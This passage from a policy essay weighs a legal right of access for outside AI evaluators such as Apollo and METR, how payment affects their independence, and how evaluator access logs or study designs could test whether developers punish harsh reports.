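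A useful right of access would need to be specific. Apollo's proposal for examining training runs, as summarised by MINT Research, distinguishes access to a model at different points in training, to its training data, and to records of how the developer responded to warning signs. Under a vague law, a developer could offer only access to the model and call it adequate. Access to the records would have provided most of what the Hugging Face agreement left out.

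The best objection to a legal right of access is that it could expose dangerous or valuable secrets, and a developer couldn't refuse an evaluator it distrusts. A licence with strict security conditions would answer part of this objection. Apollo suggests keeping the work on machines that the developer controls and limiting how much data can leave them. The double-blind method that AVERI tested with Google could also help, because neither side has to show the other its secrets. Its designers estimate that it added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. However, AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process, because Google's own services verified that the machine was secure. Evaluators can also use an encrypted machine only to test a model's answers, not to interview engineers who are worried.

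Another objection is that the law can compel a company to open its files but can't make its staff helpful. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found many of them forthcoming, but a company that is forced to admit inspectors may send lawyers to every meeting. This is a drawback, though bank examiners face the same problem and still find inspections worthwhile. Developers that wanted a better relationship with evaluators could also voluntarily offer more access than the law required.

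### Would it make the payment question easier?

A legal right of access would reduce the influence developers gain by paying evaluators only if the right belonged to the evaluator. If the law required every large developer to give a qualified auditor full access but let the developer choose the auditor, the developer could still replace a critical auditor with a more lenient one. The critical auditor would lose its access and any fee. Payment might then matter more than it does now, because guaranteed access would attract commercial auditors who would compete for developers' favour.

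If a neutral body assigned the evaluator and the law guaranteed its access for a fixed term, the developer could withhold very little. It could pay the evaluator a fixed fee directly, as the plants in Gujarat do, without gaining much influence. Who should pay would then be mostly a question of fairness, and the argument that developers create the risk would be a good reason to charge them.

A cheaper option doesn't require assigning evaluators to developers. An American rule makes bond issuers share data with rating agencies they haven't hired. A similar rule for AI would let two or three accredited evaluators, funded by donors or a levy, examine whatever a developer shows the evaluator it chose. The chosen evaluator could take a fee, but it would know that another evaluator, which the developer couldn't dismiss, was reading the same evidence. METR could be one of these additional evaluators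 today if developers agreed.

### What would settle the matter

Nobody has counted how often evaluators lose access after harsh reports. If developers invited back 90% of evaluators after a mild report and 60% after a harsh one, a study would need about 32 reports of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR lists at least seven joint assessments published between March and September 2026. At that rate, METR would take about five years to produce 64 reports, though a study of the whole field would take less time. The count would also miss evaluators who softened a report to keep their access, which Wijk and colleagues' footnote suggests is the more likely form of influence.

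It would help if evaluators published, alongside their findings, a short log of each model, dataset or interview they asked for, whether they got it, and how long they waited. Readers could then tell whether an evaluator that reported no problems had enough access to find any. Developers could also explain their refusals. OpenAI did something similar when outside reviewers made recommendations about the safety tests for its gpt-oss models. It recorded which ones it adopted and gave reasons for not adopting the rest.

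METR works unpaid at both Anthropic, where it has broad access, and OpenAI, where its access is narrow. If its teams recorded which questions they couldn't answer and why, comparing their lists would measure the effect of access with money held constant, although the two companies' models and problems also differ. A developer such as OpenAI, which already hosts both Apollo and METR, could measure the effect of money with access held constant by giving them the same files on the same training run.

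The most convincing evidence would come from documents a developer didn't choose to share. If California's lawsuit forces OpenAI to hand over internal records and a court makes them public, anyone could use them to check whether facts outside the agreed scope of the August report on the Hugging Face incident would have changed its conclusions.
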